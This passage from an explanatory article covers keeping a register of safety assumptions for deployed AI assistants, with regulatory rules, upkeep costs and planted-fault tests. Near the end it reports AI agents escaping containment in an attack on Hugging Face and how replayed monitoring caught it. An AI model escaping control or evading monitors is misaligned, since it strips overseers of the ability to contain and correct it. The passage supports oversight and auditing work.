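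OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, as well as a Californian law on catastrophic risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This resembles a register's combination of review dates and triggers, but it applies to whole reports rather than individual assumptions.

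American bank regulators have become less demanding. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance from 2011. The new version still describes sound practice. Validation includes documenting and assessing a model's design and assumptions, and a bank should consider whether several models rely on the same assumption, because they could then all go wrong at once. But a bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

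The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a bank's version of the support assistant. The bank is expected to choose suitable controls itself, and keeping a register for its chat assistant is voluntary for now. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

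### The cost of upkeep

Upkeep can be expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and that stricter isolation has caused significant costs and delays in research. Few companies need such measures, but even a small register takes time to maintain. Suppose the support company has 25 assumptions, each takes two hours to retest, and the vendor changes the model four times a year. Retesting everything after each change would take 200 hours a year. Retesting only the five assumptions with the highest scores for load multiplied by doubt after each change, and the other 20 once a year, would take 80 hours.

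Automation can reduce this work further. A script can run a boundary probe or count unfiltered replies every day with almost no human effort. People will have to spend most of their hours on assumptions that a script can't check, such as the assumption that reviewers have enough time to read long conversations.

The greater danger is that the register becomes a formality, as the Nimrod's safety case did. An owner with 25 entries to renew by Friday can change the dates without running any tests, which makes the register look better kept. The company can make this harder by filling in the dates automatically from the test logs. It can also let permission lapse when a test is overdue, because people pay more attention to an entry that can stop their work. This gives owners a reason to weaken the test, so they shouldn't be able to change its threshold alone.

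The company should keep old entries too. When an assumption no longer applies, the owner should mark it as retired and write down why. METR noticed that a claim was missing from Anthropic's 2026 report only because it had the previous list to compare against.

The best way to find out whether anyone is using the register is to make an assumption false on purpose. In a staging copy, somebody could open a harmless route to a server the company owns, then time how long it takes for the signpost to appear and for the owner to stop the runs. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. According to Business Today, the system in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the monitoring after studying the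 attack, so a planted fault that the owner doesn't know about is a harder test. It also shows whether the person named in the entry still works there.
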